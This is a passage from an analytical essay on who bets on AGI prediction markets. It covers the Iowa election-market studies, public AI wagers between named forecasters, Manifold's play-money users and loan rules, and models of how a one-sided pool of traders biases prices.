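A bettor, by contrast, loses money on a bad choice whether or not it affects anyone else. A trader who thinks the chance of an announcement is 5% and buys Yes at 12 cents expects to lose an average of 7 cents per contract. Forty contracts cost $4.80, and the expected loss is $2.80, about the price of a coffee. On $5,000 of contracts bought at the same price, the expected loss would be about $2,900.

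If expressive bettors get most of their satisfaction from having placed a bet at all, they should keep their bets tiny. They could then be numerous and still account for very little of the money bet. This argument is weaker for people who post their positions online, since a bigger bet makes a stronger statement. A delay of several years may also make the loss feel smaller.

Perhaps not many traders fit this description. Someone who feels strongly about AGI usually has strong beliefs about it too, and may think 12 cents is a bargain. The best-known study of bettors' loyalties, on election markets in Iowa, mostly supports the explanation that bettors buy because they think the price is too low.

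### Wishful betting in the Iowa markets

The University of Iowa has run small real-money election markets since 1988. In its vote-share markets, a contract on a candidate paid $1 multiplied by the candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 53 cents was a forecast of 53% of the vote. The organizers also surveyed traders about which candidate they preferred. In *Wishes, expectations and actions*, Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) used these surveys to check whether traders bought contracts on the candidates they preferred.

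Traders in two election markets tended to bet on the candidate or party they supported. In the 1988 US presidential market, supporters of George Bush bought a net 1.12 Bush contracts and sold a net 2.26 Michael Dukakis contracts on an average active day. Dukakis supporters bought a net 2.01 Dukakis contracts and sold a net 1.59 Bush contracts. In a similar market on Canada's 1993 election, supporters of the New Democratic Party had 17.4% of their net holdings in that party's contracts, compared with 4.9% for all traders. That group had only 17 traders, but supporters of the Liberals, Progressive Conservatives and Reform also leaned toward their own parties.

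Preferences also affected how traders read the news. After the third debate of 1988, 80% of Dukakis supporters thought he had done at least as well as Bush, but only 22% of Bush supporters agreed. Traders acted on such opinions. Those who thought Bush had won the first debate raised his share of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points within two days, while those who thought Dukakis had won cut Bush's share by 4.0 points.

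Forsythe and colleagues interpret this as wishful thinking, meaning that people overrated the chances of the candidate they liked. If so, the traders sincerely expected to profit, which makes them closer to committed believers than to expressive bettors. Net purchases alone can't show this, because a loyal Dukakis voter might buy Dukakis contracts without expecting him to do well. The debates suggest that the traders were sincere, since a purely expressive bettor has no need to wait for a good performance.

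The prices were still accurate, with an average error of 1.75 percentage points on the eve of the election across four large North American markets. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, had proposed that prices were accurate because marginal traders, who set them, were unbiased, even though average traders were biased. They counted traders as marginal if they regularly left orders close to the market price, as 22 of the 192 traders in 1988 did. These 22 had invested more than twice as much as the others, earned better returns and showed no statistically significant bias toward their own candidate.

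That last result is weaker than it sounds. In Bush contracts, the gap in daily net purchases between the two camps was 0.59 among marginal traders and 2.67 among the rest, which supports the explanation. In Dukakis contracts the gaps were much closer, at 2.47 and 2.95. The marginal traders' gap wasn't significant mainly because there were few of them and their trading varied widely.

Traders who dread an outcome might buy contracts on it as a hedge or sell them out of wishful thinking. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross separated these two motives in a laboratory session with ten traders and two kinds of certificate. A Blue certificate paid 50 cents with a known probability of 30%, and a Green one paid 50 cents in the other 70% of cases. In some rounds every trader also received a $2 prize if Blue came up, regardless of how they had traded, and in others they received it if Green did. A cautious trader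 with a prize riding on Blue should buy Green, to have something if Blue loses. Instead, the price of the prize color rose in nine cases out of ten.

However, the effect on the implied probability was small. Both certificates were overpriced throughout, so each one's share of their combined price is a fairer measure. Blue's share averaged 34.0% in rounds without a prize and 35.7% when everybody wanted Blue, a rise of less than two points even though the prize was worth four times a winning certificate. This was a single session, and the traders knew the true odds, which nobody knows for AGI.

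These findings are hard to apply to AGI. Every Dukakis supporter wanted him to win, but people who expect AGI soon include some who long for it and some who are terrified of it. Those who fear it will buy No if wishful thinking dominates and Yes if hedging does, so knowing how many traders hope for AGI and how many fear it would not be enough to predict which way their feelings push the price.

### Some hard cases

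An AI researcher who thinks there is a 12% chance that OpenAI will announce AGI in time might buy 100 Yes contracts at 12 cents to be on record. She is a hobbyist who trades for standing. She expects no profit, so she isn't a committed believer. She differs from an expressive bettor, though she may look like one, because she would not have bought at 20 cents and would probably buy more if the price fell to 8. Her purchase doesn't bias the price, since she pays what she thinks the contract is worth and then stops.

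A worker who buys Yes as insurance against losing a job to AI intends to hedge. But $40,000 of cover would take 40,000 contracts, which would cost $4,800 at 12 cents each. That is more than half of the $9,139 of orders on both sides of the book in June, so the price would rise well above 12 cents long before the order was filled. The contract also pays on an announcement by OpenAI, and the worker could lose the job without one. Anyone who looked into this would probably give up on the idea. A worker who spends $20 anyway gets $167 of cover, and the purchase makes more sense as an expression of fear. The size of the bet relative to the possible loss is therefore a better sign of hedging than the buyer's stated reason.

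Traders may also accept a bad price by mistake. In Iowa's 1992 presidential market, a trader holding a Bush contract could sell it for, say, 50 cents, or buy a Clinton contract for 40 cents and redeem the pair for a dollar, netting 60 cents. In the data that Forsythe and colleagues review, 34% of orders that accepted a standing offer took the worse of two such routes, and the average mistake cost about ten cents. Traders who set prices made this mistake in only 6% of their orders. Accepting a price a few cents worse is therefore weak evidence that someone bet to make a statement, especially if the bet was small.

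Promoters are the hardest to identify, because an honest enthusiast may also buy in a burst after reading an exciting article. A promoter should be willing to lose money repeatedly to hold the price up, so the best evidence would be a buyer who returns each time other traders push it back. This would be cheap to try in an order book with a few thousand dollars on offer, but it might still be poor value, since few people would notice the difference between 12% and 18%.

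### What could an insider know?

Companies already worry about employees who bet on secrets, and insider bets on subjects other than AI are easy to find. One of Knuppel's interviewees, who was about to join a large trading firm, had bet on a college football coaching job after his mother heard about it from someone who knew. Knuppel also mentions speculation about who had bet $30,000 on the US operation against Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and made $400,000. No insider is known to have traded the AGI contracts.

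An OpenAI employee who saw a draft announcement would have reason to buy Yes quickly, in large amounts, and at almost any price below a dollar. Such buying should show up afterward as a jump in price and volume a few days or hours before the news. But nobody at OpenAI in 2026 knows what the company will announce in 2029, so this kind of inside information can affect the price of a multi-year contract only near its end.

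Most of the time, an insider's useful secret would be that no announcement is planned. An employee who knew this in November could buy No on the contract that expires in December, and the purchase would look just like an ordinary trader's bet for a small return. So insiders who push the price down should be much harder to detect than those who push it up.

Employees may also know how good an unreleased model is. That could tell them something about AGI years ahead, but they have to judge what it implies, and they may overrate what they have seen. An employee who buys Yes after a few weeks with an impressive internal model would trade like a committed believer and might know no better than anyone else when the company will use the term AGI.

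### Bets with names attached

Some people bet with each other in public instead of using exchanges, giving their names, stakes and reasons. In the best-known AI bet, made in 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must convince human judges in a text conversation that it is a person. Kapor thought judges would be able to recognize a machine without a body or human experience. Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially and scientists to reverse-engineer the brain. Neither man can profit, because the $20,000 stake will go to a charity named by the winner (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The bet was the first on Long Bets, a site for long-term public bets. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern judged the site dysfunctional as a prediction market.

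The bet is still open. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in June that two language models had passed a Turing test, but the bet requires a much longer one. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), each of three judges interviews the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer must fool at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) has shown an 85% chance that Kurzweil wins.

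Matthew Barnett, who wrote that question, has been on both sides of AI bets. In April 2022, he and Besiroglu offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected dangerous AI within a few years. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could reliably handle the dishes. They would bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by January 2026, or at 3:1 odds in their own favor that no more than one would happen by 2030. Their stated motive was partly political. A widely read post had urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm, and Barnett and Besiroglu feared a hasty response.

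Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. A commenter accepting the 2030 terms, apparently Helm-Burger, wrote that the money wouldn't change much and that the aim was to convince people the belief was serious. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, and both paid years before either deadline. Barnett had come to think several of the milestones were much easier than they had looked.

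A position can reveal little about what a bettor believes. When Barnett made the 2030 bet, he said he expected to lose it. He took it because he was risking $500 to win $1,500, which is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of winning above 25%. A researcher who saw only his position would have recorded him as doubting that the milestones would arrive by 2030.

By January 2023, Barnett had changed his mind about AI and was betting on faster progress. His opponent was the economist Bryan Caplan, who had given ChatGPT a D on a midterm exam. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, Barnett wins $500 if an AI gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by January 30, 2029. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of hyped technologies disappoint. He had also won 24 public bets in a row, as Barnett mentions when explaining the challenge in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and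 gets an A*.

The bet turned against Caplan after three months. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, earning an A and fourth place in the class, he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the model might have seen the answers, so he gave it an exam for a new course, and it got the top score (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). The deadline is still two years away, but models have improved so much since those exams that Caplan is almost certain to lose.

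In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a bet whose odds are less informative than they look. Their article, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, lists ten tasks, from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. On the face of it, Brundage should accept these terms only if he thinks the chance that AI will succeed is above 91%.

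Marcus and Brundage have both promised to give away their own stakes whatever happens, so the result decides only who picks the charity. The 10:1 odds let Brundage show his confidence with almost no financial risk beyond a donation he has already pledged. Both men also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage has about a year to run. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but it came from only 54 forecasters and is too old to be much of a guide to AI now. Brundage can't win unless AI succeeds at one or more of the three most demanding creative and scientific tasks: writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Judges will have wide discretion over all three.

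In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Ho's $200,000 alone is more than twice the total volume the OpenAI contract had reached by June. The bet is still open, and its terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side only needs to believe the chance is above 20% to expect a profit.

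Some people with strong views on AI and a lot of money are willing to wait seven years for a bet to settle. They bet outside an exchange, and one reason may be that they didn't have to lock up their money. The bet has no escrow and relies on the bettors' reputations, so everyone can keep their stake invested until the end. On Polymarket, a buyer has to pay in full on the first day. Ho also couldn't have placed $200,000 in the OpenAI contract at close to the quoted price.

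### Why named bettors are a poor sample

These bets show that committed believers and skeptics exist and how they reason. They are a poor guide to the 504 wallets in the OpenAI contract, because reputation is often worth more to a named bettor than the stake, and an anonymous trader has no public reputation to protect. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan stakes $5,000 against $1,000 from Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that the world economy will neither quadruple nor halve by 2044. If either man dies first, nobody pays, but a backup judge will still name a winner. The economist Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment, complained that public bets become about the relative status of the people involved, according to a reader's comment on Caplan (2016).

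Public bets can also affect how others see the bettor. Barnett wrote in *Updating my AI timelines* that, within months of the 2022 offer, he felt others saw him as someone with long AI timelines, although he had by then shortened them. A trader on an exchange can sell after a change of mind. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt later put the chance of a crash at about one in eight, which gave him an expected loss of about $1,250, but he wrote in the discussion of the bet that he would stick to his commitment. With weeks to go, AI revenues are far above the levels that would count as a crash. Named bettors hold on to keep their word, so how long they hold is weak evidence of how long anonymous traders will wait.

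People who want others to see them bet may also choose terms that impress an audience. The writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet that the US economy would still be normal in February 2029, which he would lose if any one of a long list of conditions failed. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning and thought one of the conditions might be rash. A bet can serve its purpose even if nobody accepts it. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered to bet Elon Musk on AGI, other experts raised the pool to $500,000, and Musk never replied. Marcus later publicized a larger challenge in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*.

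Willing believers may also have little money to bet. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a believer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, and apologized for the size of the bet. That person would look like a minor bettor on an exchange, despite having already risked far more on the same belief by giving up a well-paid job to work on AI safety.

Arranging a public bet filters out most of the other motives. An insider would be foolish to sign one, it offers nothing to people who trade to collect rewards, and longshot buyers can find quicker gambles elsewhere. Even people whose beliefs would justify a bet mostly stay out. One commenter estimated that dozens or hundreds of people with short timelines had seen the 2022 offer, but only two completed a bet. The others may have been less confident than they said, or may not have noticed how easy the milestones were.

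These bets also can't show whether an anonymous market leans toward believers or skeptics. Each bet needs someone on each side, so a collection of them will look balanced even if nearly everyone interested in AI agrees. On an exchange, though, a few market makers can take the other side of a crowd's trades.

Most prediction market users probably didn't come to bet on AI. The news site The Information surveyed its subscribers, who mostly follow the technology business, and found that only one in five had ever used a prediction market. Those who had bet were most likely to have bet on politics, followed by sports.

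## Who trades AI questions for play money on Manifold?

Manifold has questions on whether AGI will arrive before each year up to 2048, while Kalshi's latest AGI deadline is 2030. Manifold's users trade under persistent usernames, explain their bets in comments and answer each other's surveys, so there is more evidence about who they are than about who owns the wallets in the OpenAI contract.

### Where the users came from

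Manifold's founders had no background in prediction markets when they pitched user-created markets to Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, which often covers forecasting and AI risk. The pitch won a grant, according to their launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A commenter on the forum later counted about $2.4 million in funding for the company from effective altruists and less than $2 million from other investors. Another commenter objected that one of the funders in the count doesn't identify with the movement.

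Manifold users discussing the site's many AI questions attributed them to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. They thought many early users had come from there, and noted that LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for warning that AI could kill everyone, was active on Manifold. This is only their impression, and nobody seems to have counted, but the site's trading data fit it. In the list of top markets in Accrue's *Manifold Markets*, the AI question with the most volume is one Alexander wrote, on whether AI will be able to generate a full high-quality movie by early 2028, which had 4,463 traders.

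*Survey Results Pt. 4* reports one user's undated survey, which drew about 150 responses. It included Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor rewards people it predicts will turn down $1,000. In the survey, 129 respondents would turn down the money, which is the popular answer on LessWrong, and 13 would take it. Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking it. Nine respondents expected a superintelligence or other advanced technology to resurrect them after death, and eight expected heaven or hell.

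Respondents agreed much less about AI. One put the chance that everyone dies at 90%, with a median timeline of eight years. Another ruled out a rogue superhuman intelligence for the next hundred years. Others gave chances of catastrophe of 2%, 3% and 15%, and most took the problem seriously. So the site has both committed believers and skeptics, but a much larger share of its users have thought about AI risk than of the general public. This is a selection gap, a difference between the people who trade and a reference population, measured here by counting people, not mana. Survey answers were not linked to balances, so the people willing to fill in a long philosophy questionnaire may own very little of the mana in AGI markets.

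### The extinction statement

Some users also have inside information. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ten days earlier, a user called Quinesweeper had opened three markets on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Manifold later interviewed several of the traders and published an account.

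Traders who knew nothing of the statement quickly pushed the May market from 50% down to 10%. Firstuserhere, a popular user who worked in AI and suspected that a letter was coming, kept buying Yes with about 300 mana (then worth $3) at a time. Another user, Hyperion, had seen the text, the signatories and the release date. On May 23 Hyperion told two friends, and all three bet heavily on Yes. CAIS, which feared that a leak would spoil its press plans, had privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. Manifold told him it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. Quinesweeper sold his Yes shares, hid some comments and changed his username, which made other users more curious.

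Firstuserhere then recognized some of the buyers as former colleagues and got the release date from them. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. They also filled the comments with memes, and some users came to believe there was no statement and that the price was high only as a joke.

Insiders would normally buy in a hurry, but these had a week and knew who the others were, so they could wait, and the price stayed far below the probability their information justified. The low price misled even Jack, then the site's top trader, who was 95% sure that somebody had inside information. Firstuserhere was buying Yes at up to 90% in the June and July markets but, until the last few days, at only 30% to 40% in the May market. Jack therefore concluded that the date was uncertain, bought No for May and lost a sizable amount.

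Another trader, Mira, had been making a market around 50%. After privately confronting Firstuserhere, Mira put more than 150,000 mana, or $1,500, into Yes. The AI researcher Katja Grace had signed the statement and heard a rumor about the release time. On the last morning, she stayed up refreshing the web page and bet as soon as it went public, moving the price from 59% to 92%. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

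Hyperion concluded that many AI markets on Manifold are "heavily insider traded", and that in this market the Yes bettors were mostly AI people while the No bettors mostly weren't. This is one participant's impression of one market, and nobody has a comparable secret about AGI in 2035. Still, the case shows that people close to the field used the site, and that some would trade on confidential information to win a currency they couldn't withdraw.

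### Playing for points

At the time, users could donate their winnings to charity, as AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, noted in its guide to forecasting sites. In 2024 Manifold tried to add cash prizes because, according to its *Why pivot*, the site wasn't working as a business. By March 2025 Manifold had told its investors that too few people used the prizes, that they made the site confusing and that users associated the brand with play money. It went back to mana alone. In May 2026, traders in a tiny Manifold market gave a 10% chance that the company's next change of business model would involve cashing out mana.

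Complaints from three hobbyists show what users get from Manifold instead of money. All three commented under *New financial system* (2026), Manifold's announcement of new borrowing rules. One wrote that he was there to have fun and de-stress and didn't need another job. Another treated the balance as a record of how well they predicted, and cared more about its growth than its size. The third said that buying mana would feel like "pay-to-win".

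Traders on the site's main AGI question also behave like hobbyists. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, one user bought 150 mana of Yes and cited a paper in which GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test. Another bet 23 mana on a later date, reasoning that an advertisement for Microsoft's Copilot still didn't show a use for generative AI. A third pointed out an arbitrage opportunity because a similar market had a different price. At the January 2026 price of roughly 100 mana to the dollar, the first two bets were worth about $1.50 and 23 cents.

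A Manifold user whose balance is tied up until 2030 can't place other bets until then, so waiting has a drawback even though mana earns no bank interest.

### Borrowing against a long bet

Manifold introduced loans mainly to deal with this, according to users commenting on *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026). Under the daily system described in *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, Manifold each day lent users 1% of the mana still locked in a bet, and they repaid the total when the market resolved. Users could borrow back 63% of their stake within 100 days and 97% within a year.

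Manifold's old loan system removed most of the penalty for locking up mana in long-dated markets, although *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues that the loans hardly help. Its example is a fair coin flip that resolves in a week, which is too short for the loans to do much. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a day and bets 100 mana loses 6.8 mana by waiting without loans and 6.6 with them. The trader who was there to de-stress had a net worth of about 121,000 mana and had been making about 4,000 a month, roughly 40% a year. For someone who discounts at that rate, locking 100 mana in a fair two-year bet costs about 49 mana, and uncapped daily loans would cut that to about 8.

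Manifold stopped the loans when it moved toward cash prizes in 2024 and later brought them back. In January 2026 it replaced the free daily loans with margin loans, which users could take at any time at 0.03% interest a day, or about 11.6% a year. It soon restored the free loans and kept the margin loans as well. It also briefly paid 5% a year on open positions, but stopped because users were creating fake markets to collect the interest. Manifold limited margin loans to subscribers, with subscriptions starting at 500 mana a month.

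Borrowing limits now matter more to long-dated traders than the interest does. Loans against any one market can't exceed 5% of a user's net worth, and on the basic subscription, free and margin loans together can't exceed 100% of it. A bet on AGI by 2030 can therefore tie up part of a user's credit for years. One commenter pointed out that this pushes people toward short markets, where they can reuse the credit sooner, and another said they would stop trading long-term. The trader with 121,000 mana could see a return of over 5% in a three-year market but had only 200 mana left to invest. Manifold warned that it would probably change the rules again.

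Ziddletwix, a large trader, gave a different explanation for thin long-dated markets. He argued that most people aren't very sensitive to small differences in expected value and that the lack of feedback puts them off instead. He also wondered whether Manifold would still exist in 2029.

### How much mana is in the AGI markets?

Traders on *AGI When?* bet on the year in which an AI could pass a long, adversarial Turing test, and Manifold uses this question for the clock on its AI page. Manifold also has a series on whether AGI will arrive before a given year, including *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, *Will we get AGI before 2029?* and *Will we get AGI before 2030?*. Anyone can add a competing question, but it may attract almost nobody, as happened with *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*.

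| Question | Traders | Volume in mana | Volume per trader | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AGI When?* | About 1,100 | 1.1 million | 1,000 | May 2026 |
| AGI before 2028 | 305 | 150,000 | 490 | May 2026 |
| AGI before 2029 | 249 | 94,000 | 380 | April 2026 |
| AGI before 2030 | 224 | 79,000 | 350 | April 2025 |
| Rival question on AGI by 2030 | 10 | 291 | 29 | May 2026 |

The main question had about twice as many traders as Polymarket's OpenAI contract. The mana traded on it would have cost about $11,000 to buy, compared with $78,000 in volume on Polymarket, and the average trader had traded only as much mana as Manifold gives each new user. There seems to be no published breakdown of who holds the positions, so it is unclear whether a few accounts hold most of the mana still at stake.

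Anyone holding a position also depends on other people's decisions about the rules. The creator of the before-a-given-year series deleted their account in early 2025, as a comment on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* records. That November the moderators tied the series to a different market on the year of AGI. On *AGI When?*, one trader had gone all in on dates after 2025 before wondering what would happen if the answer was 2051, since the options stop at 2049. (Other users replied that 2049 stands for every later year too.)

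### Whales and the markets built for them

Ziddletwix mentioned in passing that he had a balance of 2 million mana, which is nearly twice the total volume of *AGI When?* and 13 times that of the 2028 question. Traders with such large balances are known as whales. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* says that a huge amount of mana sits idle in their accounts because they have left the site or can't find enough good bets. This is an impression too, but it suggests that whales stay out of AGI markets by choice and could dominate one if they wanted to.

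Some users built markets to draw this money out, and others called these markets whalebait. One asked traders to predict how high its own trading volume would go. Its volume reached 13.9 million mana with only 51 traders, or about 270,000 each. Alexander's AI movie question had nearly as much volume but averaged only 2,700 per trader. In "Whales vs. Minnows", Yes would win if traders held at least 10,000 times as many Yes shares as there were people holding No. For each small user who bought No, the whales had to buy 10,000 more Yes shares to win. The market drew 1,366 traders and 6.3 million mana.

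Whalebait matters for AGI prices because whales can spend their winnings anywhere on the site. In principle, good forecasters accumulate mana and so gain more influence over later prices, but a user who had traded for about 400 days in a row disputed this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024. The user wrote that people could also get rich by buying mana, writing popular questions, winning at whalebait, betting on tasks they had set themselves, or trading on answers already posted in the comments, and that they could borrow, lose everything and start again with a new account. Several of the highest all-time earners turned out to have used puppet accounts.

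Another frequent user replied that most of this was false or outdated. According to this user, Manifold had begun to hide whalebait, and large whalebait markets were effectively dead. The leaderboard no longer counted profits from whalebait, and a trader known for it still ranked third. Personal markets no longer produced free mana because their creators had to fund them, and the end of loans had stopped people from getting it through abandoned accounts. The point about loans is now out of date because Manifold has brought them back. In January 2026, some users owed more on a position than they could sell it for, although the 5% limit makes it harder to lose a whole balance on one borrowed bet.

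The critic and the defender also disagreed about accuracy. In a 2023 forecasting contest run by Astral Codex Ten, Manifold did worse than a simple average of forecasts from the same number of people. The defender conceded this but said that the site was young and that most of its current top traders hadn't joined or had too little mana to move prices. The critic also cited Brier scores of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus. A Brier score averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. But the two sites' questions were not all the same, and a site with harder questions will score worse even if its users are just as good at forecasting.

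The critic's most important point for AGI questions was that users from similar backgrounds may err in the same direction, in which case their bad bets would not cancel out. The critic extended this point to the politics of the people at Manifold's conference, and several commenters objected that the post mixed two separate complaints.

Even if the biggest balances belong to the best forecasters, those traders earned them on questions that have already resolved. About a third of the markets in Accrue's list, including the largest, are about US elections. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AGI, and no market has yet paid anyone for correctly predicting when AGI would arrive.

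## When does a one-sided group of traders move the price?

If most of the people who trade AGI contracts expect AGI soon, the price of Yes may be too high, depending on how much money they bring and who will bet against them. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) analyzes this for elections, and most of its algebra applies to any yes-or-no contract.

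### The price-error formula

Let *q* be a trader's probability for the event and *p* the price of Yes. Crane and Strumpf assume that each trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between the two:

x_i = λ_i (q_i − p)

A positive *x* means that trader *i* buys Yes, and a negative *x* means that the trader buys No. The weight λ (lambda) is the strength with which a trader acts on a disagreement with the price. Someone with twice the λ buys twice as many contracts for the same gap. Every Yes contract needs a matching No, so the purchases of all traders must sum to zero, which gives

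p = Σ λ_i q_i / Σ λ_i

The price is therefore the average belief, with each trader counted by money and not by head. Subtracting the true probability, *q\**, gives the error in the price:

B = Σ λ_i (q_i − q\*) / Σ λ_i

So the error in the price equals the dollar-weighted mean of the traders' errors. The "true" probability here is the best estimate that the available information supports. The formula follows from the assumption about demand, so no data could refute it without also refuting that assumption. Researchers can use it to identify what they would have to measure.

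Suppose a few dozen people trade a contract on an AGI announcement whose true probability is 30%. Believers put it at 60% and have $6,000 between them. Skeptics put it at 10% and have $3,000. The price will be

(6,000 × 0.60 + 3,000 × 0.10) / 9,000 = 43%

which is 13 points too high. The believers are 30 points too high with two-thirds of the money, and the skeptics are 20 points too low with the other third.

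Adding more traders of the same kinds, in the same proportions, doesn't make the price more accurate. With $6 million of believers' money and $3 million of skeptics', the price would still be 43%, and the larger market would make it look more trustworthy. An accurate price also doesn't show that the traders are sensible. If the believers had $3,600 and the skeptics $5,400, their errors would cancel and the price would be exactly 30%, although no trader believed that number.

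If a neutral trader who thinks the probability is 30% and has $100,000 joins the market, the price falls to 31%. If the neutral trader's weight is only $850, the price falls only to 42%. On PredictIt, a US political exchange, $850 was the most anyone could invest in a contract. The limit would not affect the believers if each had only a few hundred dollars.

### Why an unrepresentative pool is not enough

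Crane and Strumpf argue that the predominance of young men among election-market traders, which critics often point out, matters only if young men also bet differently. The distortion is the product of the dollar-weighted selection gap and type dependence, which is how strongly a trader's side depends on who the trader is rather than on evidence about the outcome. If either is zero, there is no distortion.

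In the AGI example, suppose that all the believers work in technology and none of the skeptics do. Suppose also that the reference population is people who follow AI news, and that half of them work in technology. If the technology workers and the others each hold the same views as the traders from their own group, the population's average belief is 35%. Technology workers make up 50% of this population but have 67% of the money in the market, a selection gap of 17 points. The two groups' beliefs are 50 points apart. Multiplying 0.167 by 0.50 gives 8.3 points, the difference between the price of 43.3% and the population's average belief of 35%.

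The other 5 points of error come from the reference population, which is itself too optimistic, so even a perfectly representative market would have them. If everyone who follows AI reads the same few forecasts and those forecasts are wrong, the price will be wrong no matter who trades.

Crane and Strumpf also consider traders who assume that other people resemble them. A Republican trader might overestimate how Republican the average voter is. To a first approximation, the price error is then

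Q′(μ) × ρ × Δ

where Δ is the dollar-weighted selection gap, ρ is the strength of the projection and Q′(μ) is the amount by which the forecast changes when the trader's picture of the average voter changes. AGI has no electorate, so this doesn't carry over literally. A programmer whose own job AI has transformed could make a similar mistake by assuming that it has changed other jobs just as much.

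Bias is harder to identify when a trader's type can affect what they know about AI. Being a Republican gives a trader little information about whether a Republican will win, so a strong link between party and position looks like bias. But working at an AI laboratory may well teach someone how fast the technology is improving. If laboratory staff buy Yes and everyone else buys No, the staff may be biased or they may know more, and it is impossible to tell which from the trades alone. The example avoids this problem only because it assumes that the true probability is 30%.

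### Cautious traders and all-in traders

The assumption that traders buy in proportion to their disagreement needs some defense. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive it from a common model of caution, logarithmic utility. Under this model, going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much to a person as going from $2,000 to $4,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad. A trader with wealth *y* chooses the number of contracts *x* that maximizes

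q log(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) log(y − xp)

If the event happens, each Yes contract gains 1 − *p*, and if it doesn't, each one loses *p*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

This is Crane and Strumpf's demand with λ equal to wealth divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Since *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every trader, it cancels when we average, and the price is the mean belief weighted by wealth.

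The wealthier group can stake less money. At the price of 43%, believers in the example spend about $1,765 on Yes, 29% of their money, while skeptics spend about $2,308 on the same number of No contracts, 77% of theirs. Trade logs record stakes but almost never how much money a trader held back. A researcher who could see only the stakes would conclude that skeptics dominated the market, although the believers have twice as much money and are the reason the price is too high.

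The distinction also changes the effect of the $850 limit. The 42% figure assumes the neutral trader has only $850 in total and would stake a fraction of it. A rich trader constrained by the limit would put the full $850 into No, and the price would fall to just under 40%.

Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, instead assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their expected profit. Each trader stakes their whole budget on Yes if the price is even slightly below their belief, and on No if it is slightly above. A dollar buys 1/*p* Yes contracts or 1/(1 − *p*) No contracts, and traders must buy equal numbers of each, so the price must equal the share of dollars held by traders whose beliefs are above it.

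In the AGI example, this gives 60%. At 50 cents, the believers' $6,000 would buy 12,000 Yes contracts, but the skeptics' $3,000 would buy only 6,000 No contracts, so the price has to rise. Because two-thirds of the money is on Yes, the price would reach 67 cents if the believers kept buying, but they stop at 60 cents because they no longer expect a profit. At that price, the skeptics buy 7,500 No contracts, and the believers spend $4,500 on the matching Yes contracts and keep $1,500. The price would also be 60 cents if the skeptics thought the probability was 50% instead of 10%.

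| Traders in the market | Price with cautious (log-utility) traders | Price with risk-neutral traders |
|---|---|---|
| Believers and skeptics | 43% | 60% |
| The same, plus a neutral trader with $850 | 42% | 60% |
| The same, plus a neutral trader with $100,000 | 31% | 30% |

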